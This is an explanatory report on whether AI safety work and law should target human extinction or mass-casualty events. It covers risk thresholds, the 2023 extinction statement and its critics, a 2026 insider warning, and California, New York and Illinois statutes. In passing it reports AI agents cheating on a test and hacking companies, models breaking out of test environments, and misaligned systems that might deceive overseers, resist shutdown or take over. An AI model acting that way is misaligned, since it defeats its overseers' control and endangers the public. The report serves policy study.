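# Extinction or Mass Casualties: Which AI Catastrophes Should Safety Work and Policy Target?

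## The two targets and the scale of harm between them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause death or damage on a very large scale. Many researchers, companies and governments now work on reducing this risk, but they disagree about which catastrophe to target. Some focus on human extinction, or on a permanent loss of human control, which they consider about as bad. Others focus on disasters that are much smaller but, in their view, much more likely, such as an attack with a biological weapon made with an AI model's help.

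The disagreement has practical consequences because nobody can prevent everything. Legislators have to describe the harm a bill covers, companies have to decide which dangerous abilities to test their models for, and foundations with fixed budgets have to choose between research proposals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, opens by citing ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, which advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and devoting effort in proportion to the expected harm. This advice is hard to apply to AI because extinction has an enormous impact and informed people differ widely on its likelihood, so the ranking depends largely on whose estimate is used.

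### Terms

Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. A pandemic that killed even the last isolated groups of survivors would be an example. Disempowerment is a lasting state in which humans survive but no longer decide their own future. This could happen if governments, armies and firms handed their decisions to AI systems one after another, until people had no realistic way of taking them back. People might still live comfortably in that state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the power to overrule or replace the systems.

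An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The term covers extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also includes a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could possibly be similarly bad. The usual answer is the outcomes above other than extinction, though whether they are as bad as extinction is a question of values.

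A global catastrophe does serious damage to human well-being across the world, as the influenza pandemic of 1918 did. A sub-existential catastrophe kills very many people or does very great damage, but humanity as a whole can still recover, as it did from the Second World War. The two terms overlap because every global catastrophe so far has been sub-existential, though a future one could be existential. A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate act that kills or injures dozens of people or more. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, are an example.

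### From fifty people to everyone

The harms considered here range from 50 casualties, a figure that appears in several recent AI laws and bills, to the death of the entire world population of about 8.3 billion. The upper figure is 166 million times the lower, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude.

The best-known mark between the two targets comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008). Bostrom and Ćirković count an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately left the range between these vague. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) simplified this to a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage.

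Others use lower thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to use five levels of severity, the highest of which, "catastrophic", starts above one million deaths or $100 billion. On that scale, 1 to 99 casualties counts as "substantial", so an event that meets a legal threshold of 50 could fall well below "catastrophic". Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million is 200,000 times the lawmakers' 50.

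The financial thresholds differ too. Bostrom and Ćirković's pairs work out to $1 million per death, compared with $100,000 at the top level of the expert survey. A purely financial disaster therefore qualifies at a much smaller loss on the survey's scale.

| Deaths | Factors of ten above 50 | What lies at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Casualty figure in several AI laws and bills, where injuries may count too |
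| 10,000 | 2.3 | Too small for a global catastrophe, according to Bostrom and Ćirković |
| 1 million | 4.3 | Start of the "catastrophic" level used by Saeri and colleagues |
| 10 million | 5.3 | A global catastrophe, according to Bostrom and Ćirković |
| 830 million | 7.2 | A tenth of humanity |
| 8.3 billion | 8.2 | Extinction |

Every row of this table except the last, human extinction, has a historical precedent. The Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza and both world wars each killed more than 10 million people, and the Black Death may have killed about a tenth of the people then alive. Extinction is close to the row above it when measured in factors of ten, but it would kill about 7.5 billion more people and leave no one to rebuild.

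Disempowerment does not fit in the table because it might kill nobody. Saeri and colleagues faced this difficulty when they put "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths, and they concede that it may belong nearer to a hundred million. A target defined only by deaths leaves out one of the outcomes that people focused on extinction most want to prevent.

### Two routes to harm

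In deliberate misuse, a person wants to do harm and an AI model makes it easier. The model may work as its developer intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how a model could help someone make a biological weapon by explaining the relevant science, giving laboratory instructions and helping to find out why a procedure failed. Uplift is how much more the person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as an internet search. The person still needs equipment and regulated materials and has to do difficult work by hand, and experts disagree about how much protection these obstacles still give. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Cyberattacks involve fewer material obstacles, since models can find software flaws and write malicious code, but deaths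 would mostly follow indirectly, for instance from the failure of a hospital or a power grid.

In a loss of control, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This can happen without a malicious person. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three conditions would allow it: the systems have the necessary abilities (hiding their behaviour, carrying out long plans, evading countermeasures), they tend to use these abilities against people's intentions, and people deploy them where they have the access to do damage. Someone could instruct a system to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored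 it and went to the old spot. That is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a wrong goal might also deceive its overseers or resist shutdown to keep pursuing it. Loss of control can also be passive, when people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system working against them.

Experts disagree about loss of control. Some think it could plausibly lead even to extinction, while others expect that AI will never have the abilities needed or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The 2026 report, using evidence from before December 2025, concluded that the systems of the day could not cause loss of control. The Hugging Face attack came later, when a swarm of AI agents hacked various companies while trying to cheat on a test (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

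The split between mass casualties and extinction only loosely matches the split between misuse and loss of control. Smith (2026), in *Here's how we're all going to die*, considers the main danger to be one angry person with an obedient model and a biological weapon, a misuse scenario that he says ends in extinction. Loss-of-control scenarios vary in how far and how fast the damage spreads.

Much more has to go wrong for either route to end in extinction than in disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps: a hazardous process has real effects, these spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation follows, and then survival or recovery fails as well. A convincing case for the first four steps establishes a terrible disaster. The last step needs its own argument, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would probably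 adapt. The steps for gradual disempowerment are different and need not include a disaster.

### Three positions

People who put extinction first argue that it is final. Humanity can learn from a disaster it survives, but Bostrom and Ćirković argue that it must not let even one existential disaster happen, and so has to act beforehand. Another argument uses expected value, the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) observes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% (he evidently means a tenth of a percentage point) would save over eight million lives in expectation, though he adds that he does not know how worried he ought to be. His figure includes only people now alive. Giving weight to future generations makes it far larger, but how much weight they deserve is among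 the most disputed questions in ethics.

In politics, this position has led to a one-sentence warning about extinction, which leading AI scientists and executives signed in 2023, and to some drastic proposals since. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that to avoid extinction, all the relevant companies and governments would have to coordinate to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In September 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years for people who work on it.

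The case for putting mass casualties first rests on likelihood and on evidence. Attacks that kill dozens or thousands have happened, investigators can study them, and a developer can test whether a model would help with the next one. Benthall's objection to extinction talk lends this view some support. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He grants that extinction exposes a vast amount of value, but complains that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard, and thinks more mundane losses far likelier. (Mundane losses include many that kill nobody, so his argument could equally lead away from both targets.)

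Preventing an attack that would certainly have killed 10,000 people saves as many expected lives as lowering the probability of extinction by about 1.2 in a million. Someone who accepts expected value can still prioritize preventing the attack, but they have to believe that the available work on extinction would lower the probability by less than that for the same money, or that nobody can tell whether the work has any effect. The second belief is easier to defend than it may sound, because no one can measure a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an event that has never happened.

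On the third view, the choice rarely changes what anyone should do. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, tends to treat the dangers together. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of advanced models covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A single testing regime would then serve both targets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing all these risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he traced both misuse and loss of control to developers' choices. Misuse, he argued, depends on their safeguards and tests, and control depends on how they train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back.

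This may be right about testing and pace, but it does not hold for every measure. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that different mechanisms of harm need not share causes or safeguards. A ban on superintelligence would leave in place any existing model that can help an attacker. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder but would do little about a misaligned system that doesn't need a pathogen. The only way to find out how often the two targets need different safeguards is to examine the safeguards one at a time.

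### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers the whole scale. Bostrom and Ćirković note that scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact from craters and surveys of the sky, but they saw no rigorous way to assign a probability to a terrorist attack with a biological agent in the next decade. AI is harder still because the systems keep changing. Statistics of past disasters are most useful for the lower and middle rows of the table, and applying them near the top requires extrapolation. Forecasts and surveys can address the top rows too, but they record what people believe. Laboratory trials and real incidents show what particular AI systems have done, usually at a scale far below a catastrophe. Public statements, laws and company policies show which target people have chosen, and experiments can test how an audience responds to a warning about extinction. How much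 worse it is to lose everyone than to lose nearly everyone is a moral question that data cannot settle.

Bostrom and Ćirković called it "misplaced scientism" to work only on the dangers that can be measured, because that would leave out many of the largest risks. But a lack of data does not make those risks any more probable, and proof that an AI system can cause serious harm is proof of only the early steps on a long path to extinction.

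## The 2023 extinction statement, its critics and the renewed dispute of 2026

The best-known public argument for making extinction the target is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released it on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

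The heads of three leading AI companies signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the American congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former United Nations official for disarmament. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had already dismissed such warnings.

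According to the statement's preamble, experts were already discussing many risks from AI, but people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center wanted to help them speak up and to make it common knowledge how many people worried about extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

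Hendrycks kept the statement short and left out policies so that people who disagreed about the dangers or the remedies could still sign. A menu of 30 interventions, he said, "dilutes the message". Two months earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development. According to Time, the most powerful people at the AI companies did not sign that letter, and many critics thought a pause implausible.

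### Extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war

The sentence lists extinction, a single outcome, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which are events that vary in size. Humanity has recovered from every pandemic so far, and from the two atomic bombs dropped in 1945. Governments prepare for both dangers mainly because they could kill millions of people, and few officials would say they matter only if they could kill everyone. Anyone who accepts the comparison therefore also accepts that a danger can be a global priority without threatening the whole species, which is what people who put mass casualties first believe.

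The statement's loose wording helped it gather signatures. "Extinction from AI" covers both a virus that a terrorist designs with a model's help and a misaligned superintelligence, so people who feared either could sign. Nobody had to commit to a probability, a date or a mechanism. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign, so the signatures are weak evidence of how likely extinction is. But they do show that hundreds of well-informed people thought the possibility deserved serious attention.

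Read strictly, the 2023 statement does not cover permanent disempowerment. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks listed disempowerment among the "immediate" risks, along with misinformation and malicious use, so he evidently meant something milder than permanent disempowerment.

People also disagreed about what the comparison meant. Hendrycks wanted the same effort for AI that countries had made together to reduce the risk of nuclear war. The headline of his press release went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* said the signatories thought AI was as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war, a claim about probability that none of them had signed. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Vice about putting AI on the same level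 as climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

### Is extinction plausible?

Many critics thought the signatories had not shown how AI could kill everyone. Luccioni called the danger "very hypothetical", and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, spoke of science-fiction scenarios. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in more detail that July in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*.

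Richards and colleagues argued that AI does not fit any of the ways in which one species has wiped out another: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and networks, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive until machines could do everything from mining metals to building data centres. It could not hunt people unless it controlled weapons. And people decide how many data centres to build, and so how much AI affects the climate. Each obstacle is a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and intervene. They did not call extinction impossible, and they accepted that AI far short of superintelligence could help to cause millions of deaths, for example if a government built it into its nuclear forces.

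Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical review, replied that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack its way to weapons and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They thought it more promising to stop before anyone builds such a system. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and no leading company had joined the six-month pause. (One of the reviewers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for that pause.)

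This is a good answer to the objection that people could just switch the system off. It is less convincing on whether the system would still depend on human workers. Swoboda and colleagues say that a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help, but trading and hacking don't by themselves keep a power station running. Their argument supports a permanent loss of control better than it supports extinction, which would at least have to wait until the system no longer needed those workers.

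### Is it urgent?

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the statement came out. They accepted that recent progress might have made it more likely that some future AI would wipe out humanity, but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the signatories thought the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, as Lazar and colleagues suspected most of them did, then harms already happening should come first.

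The harms they had in mind were mostly inequality and the loss of freedom, which need not kill anyone. They also argued that a "rogue human" with an AI's help is far more likely than a rogue AI to do the same harm, and to do it much sooner, which bears directly on mass casualties.

Hendrycks replied to the general complaint on Twitter. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He thought it would be reckless to work only on present harms, and also reckless to ignore them. Brauner and Chan, who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present and future harms share causes. One is that developers can't reliably make a system do what they intend. They gave the example of an algorithm that was supposed to allocate health care by need but used past spending to measure it. Because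 hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan feared the same kind of mistake in far more powerful systems. They thought independent audits and public oversight of computing power would help against both present and future harms, though they admitted that the work sometimes differs.

Richards and colleagues answered "yes/and" by arguing that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and calling something a global priority takes some attention away from other problems. This seems right to me about budgets, but not about every measure. A foundation that can afford only one of two projects has to choose, but an auditor can look for bias and for signs that a system evades control in the same visit.

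Richards and colleagues' comparison of concern about extinction to Pascal's wager is weaker. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. The death of 8.3 billion people would be a finite loss, and someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance is not relying on a tiny probability. The real disagreement is over whether the chance is anywhere near that high.

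Swoboda and colleagues also examined whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and found little evidence that it does. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias and fraud. Politicians still acted on present harms, but these examples don't show what they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers have since tested the effect on the public.

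The review also considers a version of the "rogue human" argument, which holds that if AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as greed or carelessness, dealing with those failings may be enough and nobody needs to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that almost any disaster involves a human failing somewhere, so this advice is no use until someone says which failings matter. Finding that out may require studying the extreme scenarios.

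### Who benefits, and why extinction?

Bender told Vice that the statement looked like a media stunt. She said it made the companies' products seem more powerful than they were and took attention away from surveillance, biased systems and exploited workers. Lazar and colleagues were more worried about power. They thought rules against future rogue systems would strengthen the companies calling for such rules. In their view, these companies wanted to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". Altman gave critics some grounds for suspicion. He had called for regulation, but the week before the statement he had said OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of the EU's planned AI law.

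Brauner and Chan replied that most signatories, themselves included, were academics who did not work for industry. Swoboda and colleagues added that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco firms did, and that a company that frightens politicians may get stricter rules than it wanted. Both replies make it harder to believe that the whole statement was a ploy. The companies could still have benefited from a warning that other people gave sincerely, but a selfish motive would not make the warning false.

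Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, raised a different objection, asking why something should need "to be framed as an 'existential risk' in order to matter". Her objection is the most relevant to the choice between the two targets because it doesn't depend on whether AI could cause extinction. Someone can believe that it could and still think that an attack that killed a million people would be reason enough to pass laws and fund research.

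The Center for AI Safety agreed that lesser harms matter. A week later, in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, it listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as risks that people must address, and supported a proposal from AI ethics researchers to make developers liable for the harm their systems cause. The statement's preamble gives a practical reason for focusing on extinction, which is that people found the most severe risks hard to talk about. The moral reason, that losing everyone is far worse than losing very many people, needs a separate argument, which the 22-word statement had no room for.

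### The warning of September 2026

Official interest in extinction had faded by 2025. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, welcomed policymakers' move away from the subject at that year's AI summit in Paris. It accepted that building superintelligence without solving misalignment would be extremely risky. But it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as a human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time.

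On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

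Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained, but he did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. He wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat), as quoted in The Washington Times (2026).

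Coxon's resignation attracted much more support from colleagues than other resignations had. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on preventing misalignment, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising systems more capable than people, agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hinton also supported Coxon, as did Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its non-profit foundation that week. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented them all as backing a warning of extinction, but they described different outcomes.

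| Person | Outcome described | Likelihood and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | No figure; by the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Above 10% within a decade |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | No figure; possibly in the next few years |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control, after which "most people could die" | "Meaningful risk" in the very near term |
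| Hinton | Human extinction | 10% is "not unreasonable"; no date |

Christiano's outcome would be an existential catastrophe, but some people would survive. Marks allowed for disempowerment or some other outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, and recalled that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" without saying what that meant. On 12 September, according to the Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei warned more specifically that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Such a takeover could be a very serious disaster, but people could survive it.

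Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, and nobody can measure the true figure. TheWrap quoted him as saying that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The summer's break-outs are therefore relevant to his estimate only as a sign of how later systems might behave.

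### Who rejected it, and how the old objections fared

Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, called the warning a "doom loop". According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he expected the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government to reduce the harm. He was expressing confidence more than arguing against any step on the way to extinction. He was also not neutral, since his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected more specifically that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, though he considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks.

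The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the most detailed rejection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He assumed that Hubinger was mainly worried about one kind of agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next action and then carries it out. The dangerous versions have hacking tools, a model without its usual guardrails and few limits on their actions, and they run for days without supervision. Newport does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he wrote that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". He wanted companies to stop developing these agents, and thought that doing so would cost them almost no revenue.

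Newport therefore rejects extinction as the target but demands a stricter measure than many people who accept it. His argument has a gap, because the limits of today's agents do not refute Hubinger, who was worried about future systems that self-improvement would produce. To refute him, Newport would need to argue that self-improvement cannot produce such systems, but he mostly just states his doubt.

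Suspicion of the companies' motives was the 2023 objection that returned most strongly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that Axios put at up to $2 trillion, and critics said that frightening claims would raise the price and invite regulation that suited the largest companies. This theory fits Coxon poorly, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported him saying that he left two months before any of his equity was due to vest. Hubinger and Marks still worked for the company, and Coxon's sacrifice is not evidence of their motives. Even so, admitting to having no plan for controlling a future product seems unlikely to attract investors, and many people considered Hubinger's post a blunder.

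Brauner and Chan's earlier reply had also become somewhat less convincing, because the most prominent warnings in 2026 came from inside AI companies. Insiders have seen models that the public has not, which gives their opinion more weight, but they also have more to gain or lose.

The complaint that nobody had explained how everyone would die still largely held. Axios' editors thought it reckless to ignore the insiders but described the warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon named some abilities he expected soon, such as hacking anything and acquiring "real power and resources". These would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but they don't explain why it would kill everyone.

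The claim that there was plenty of time had weakened most. Brookings had based it on the inability of AI agents to do AI research. That premise was out of date within a year, because frontier models had become much more autonomous and much better at speeding up AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the systems of the next few years would probably drive more and more of their own development.

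Lazar and colleagues had suspected that most signatories considered the danger distant, and had said that if it was near, the companies should shut down. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about a decade or less. The usual explanation for why the companies didn't shut down is the fear of rivals that Coxon had described. That explanation is convenient for anyone who would rather not stop, and Coxon had decided that he could no longer accept it. But fear of rivals is also a reason for companies to stop together, an option that Lazar and colleagues had left out. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

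The worry that extinction warnings distract from present harms also looked weaker. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, cites a survey in which 64% of respondents opposed rapid data-centre construction and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. He suggests that this anger prepared the public for Coxon's message. If so, a present grievance helped the extinction warning spread, although the timing alone cannot prove it.

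Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told people what to do. Lazar and colleagues had similarly asked for less alarm and more discussion of action. This criticism was fairer in 2023, when Hendrycks had left out remedies on purpose. By September 2026, Congress had two bills before it, one to establish oversight of advanced models and another to pause advanced development until safety rules were in place. Coxon thought the summer's incidents had made pacing agreements between American companies more viable, but he did not think the country was on track to prevent a global race.

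Coxon's post passed 150 million views. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post drew 6.1 million, and a resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg compares the response to Coxon's post to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is a poor guide to whether he was right.

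## Casualty and damage thresholds in AI laws and bills

AI laws in California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are far below extinction, but they have no upper limit, so an event that killed everyone would also qualify. A developer has the same duties whether the disaster it can foresee would kill 60 people or eight billion. The definition mostly excludes permanent human disempowerment, which might kill nobody.

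### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, defined "critical harm" to include the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused "mass casualties". The definition also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Other grave harms "of comparable severity" counted too. The bill never gave a number for mass casualties, so a court might have had to decide whether 15 deaths were enough. It would also have placed heavy duties on developers, who would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and could not have released one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

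Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and argued that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He did not object to the level of harm it addressed. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the next bill, SB 53, tried to turn that advice into law. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two.

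SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number of people killed or seriously injured. In the summer of 2025, an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the threshold as more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. By the committee's September analysis, legislators had lowered the first figure to more than 50 people and kept the second. Newsom signed this version on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

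New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, originally set its threshold at 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It also had a narrower test of causation, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to match California's law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still gives New York's threshold as 100 people, while Latham & Watkins gives it as more than 50. Skadden probably used the text from before the amendments.

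Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two laws' definitions. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's amended act. Lawmakers quoted by Capitol News Illinois estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, which would make their shared definition close to a national standard.

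Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the threshold should be 50. SB 53's findings don't mention the number. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the figures as a political compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted lower thresholds, and the industry, which wanted higher ones. That would fit the drop from 100 to 50, but it doesn't explain why the bargaining stopped there. Others then copied California's number, so the agreement between three states isn't evidence that their legislatures independently found 50 to be the right threshold.

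The two thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, also imply a rate of $20 million per casualty. The earlier draft implied $10 million per casualty, and Bostrom and Ćirković's definition of a global catastrophe implies $1 million per death. Legislators may not have intended to set such a rate.

### What SB 53's definition covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things.

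SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but doesn't give a minimum probability. In American law, a risk is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it. "Material" roughly means large enough to matter. Someone could argue that a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 deaths is too small to be material, but it is less clear that they could argue this about the same chance of extinction. In securities law, the Supreme Court decided in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether a possible event is material depends on its probability and magnitude together. If a court read SB 53 that way, a small chance of an enormous disaster could count, but courts don't have to apply the securities-law test to SB 53.

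The words "materially contribute" mean that the model need not be the only cause, or even the main one. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is still responsible for the attack, but the model's help in making the pathogen may be a material contribution. The definition covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, so it can apply to a model that a company uses only internally, or to one that thieves could steal from the company's servers.

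Serious injuries count toward the threshold as well as deaths, though news reports often give the impression that only deaths do. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, about a federal draft with the same figures, referred to 50 deaths, whereas TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) correctly included serious injuries. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people and severely injured about 50 others, would fall far short of the threshold if only deaths counted, but would probably pass it under the actual wording. The property test requires no casualties. Property may be intangible, so destroyed data could count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

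The phrase "single incident" excludes harm that builds up over several incidents. If a model helped with ten unconnected attacks that each killed ten people, 100 people would die, but no single attack would reach the threshold of 51 deaths. The phrase also excludes most versions of gradual disempowerment, because there may be no identifiable incident.

The model must also do one of the following:

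- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In the statute, these are ways of causing the casualties or damage, so a model that evades control does not meet the definition unless more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage could foreseeably follow. Some summaries, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, instead list them as separate kinds of catastrophic risk.

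The second item leaves a gap. If a criminal directs each step of a model's attack on a hospital network, the model is acting with meaningful human oversight, so the attack may fall outside the definition no matter how many patients die. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53's list also omits help with conventional explosives.

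SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This makes the law partly about uplift, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little. The second is risk from a model combined with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm. The third is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so the law would not cover the nuclear danger that Richards and colleagues described as long as the government's use of AI was lawful.

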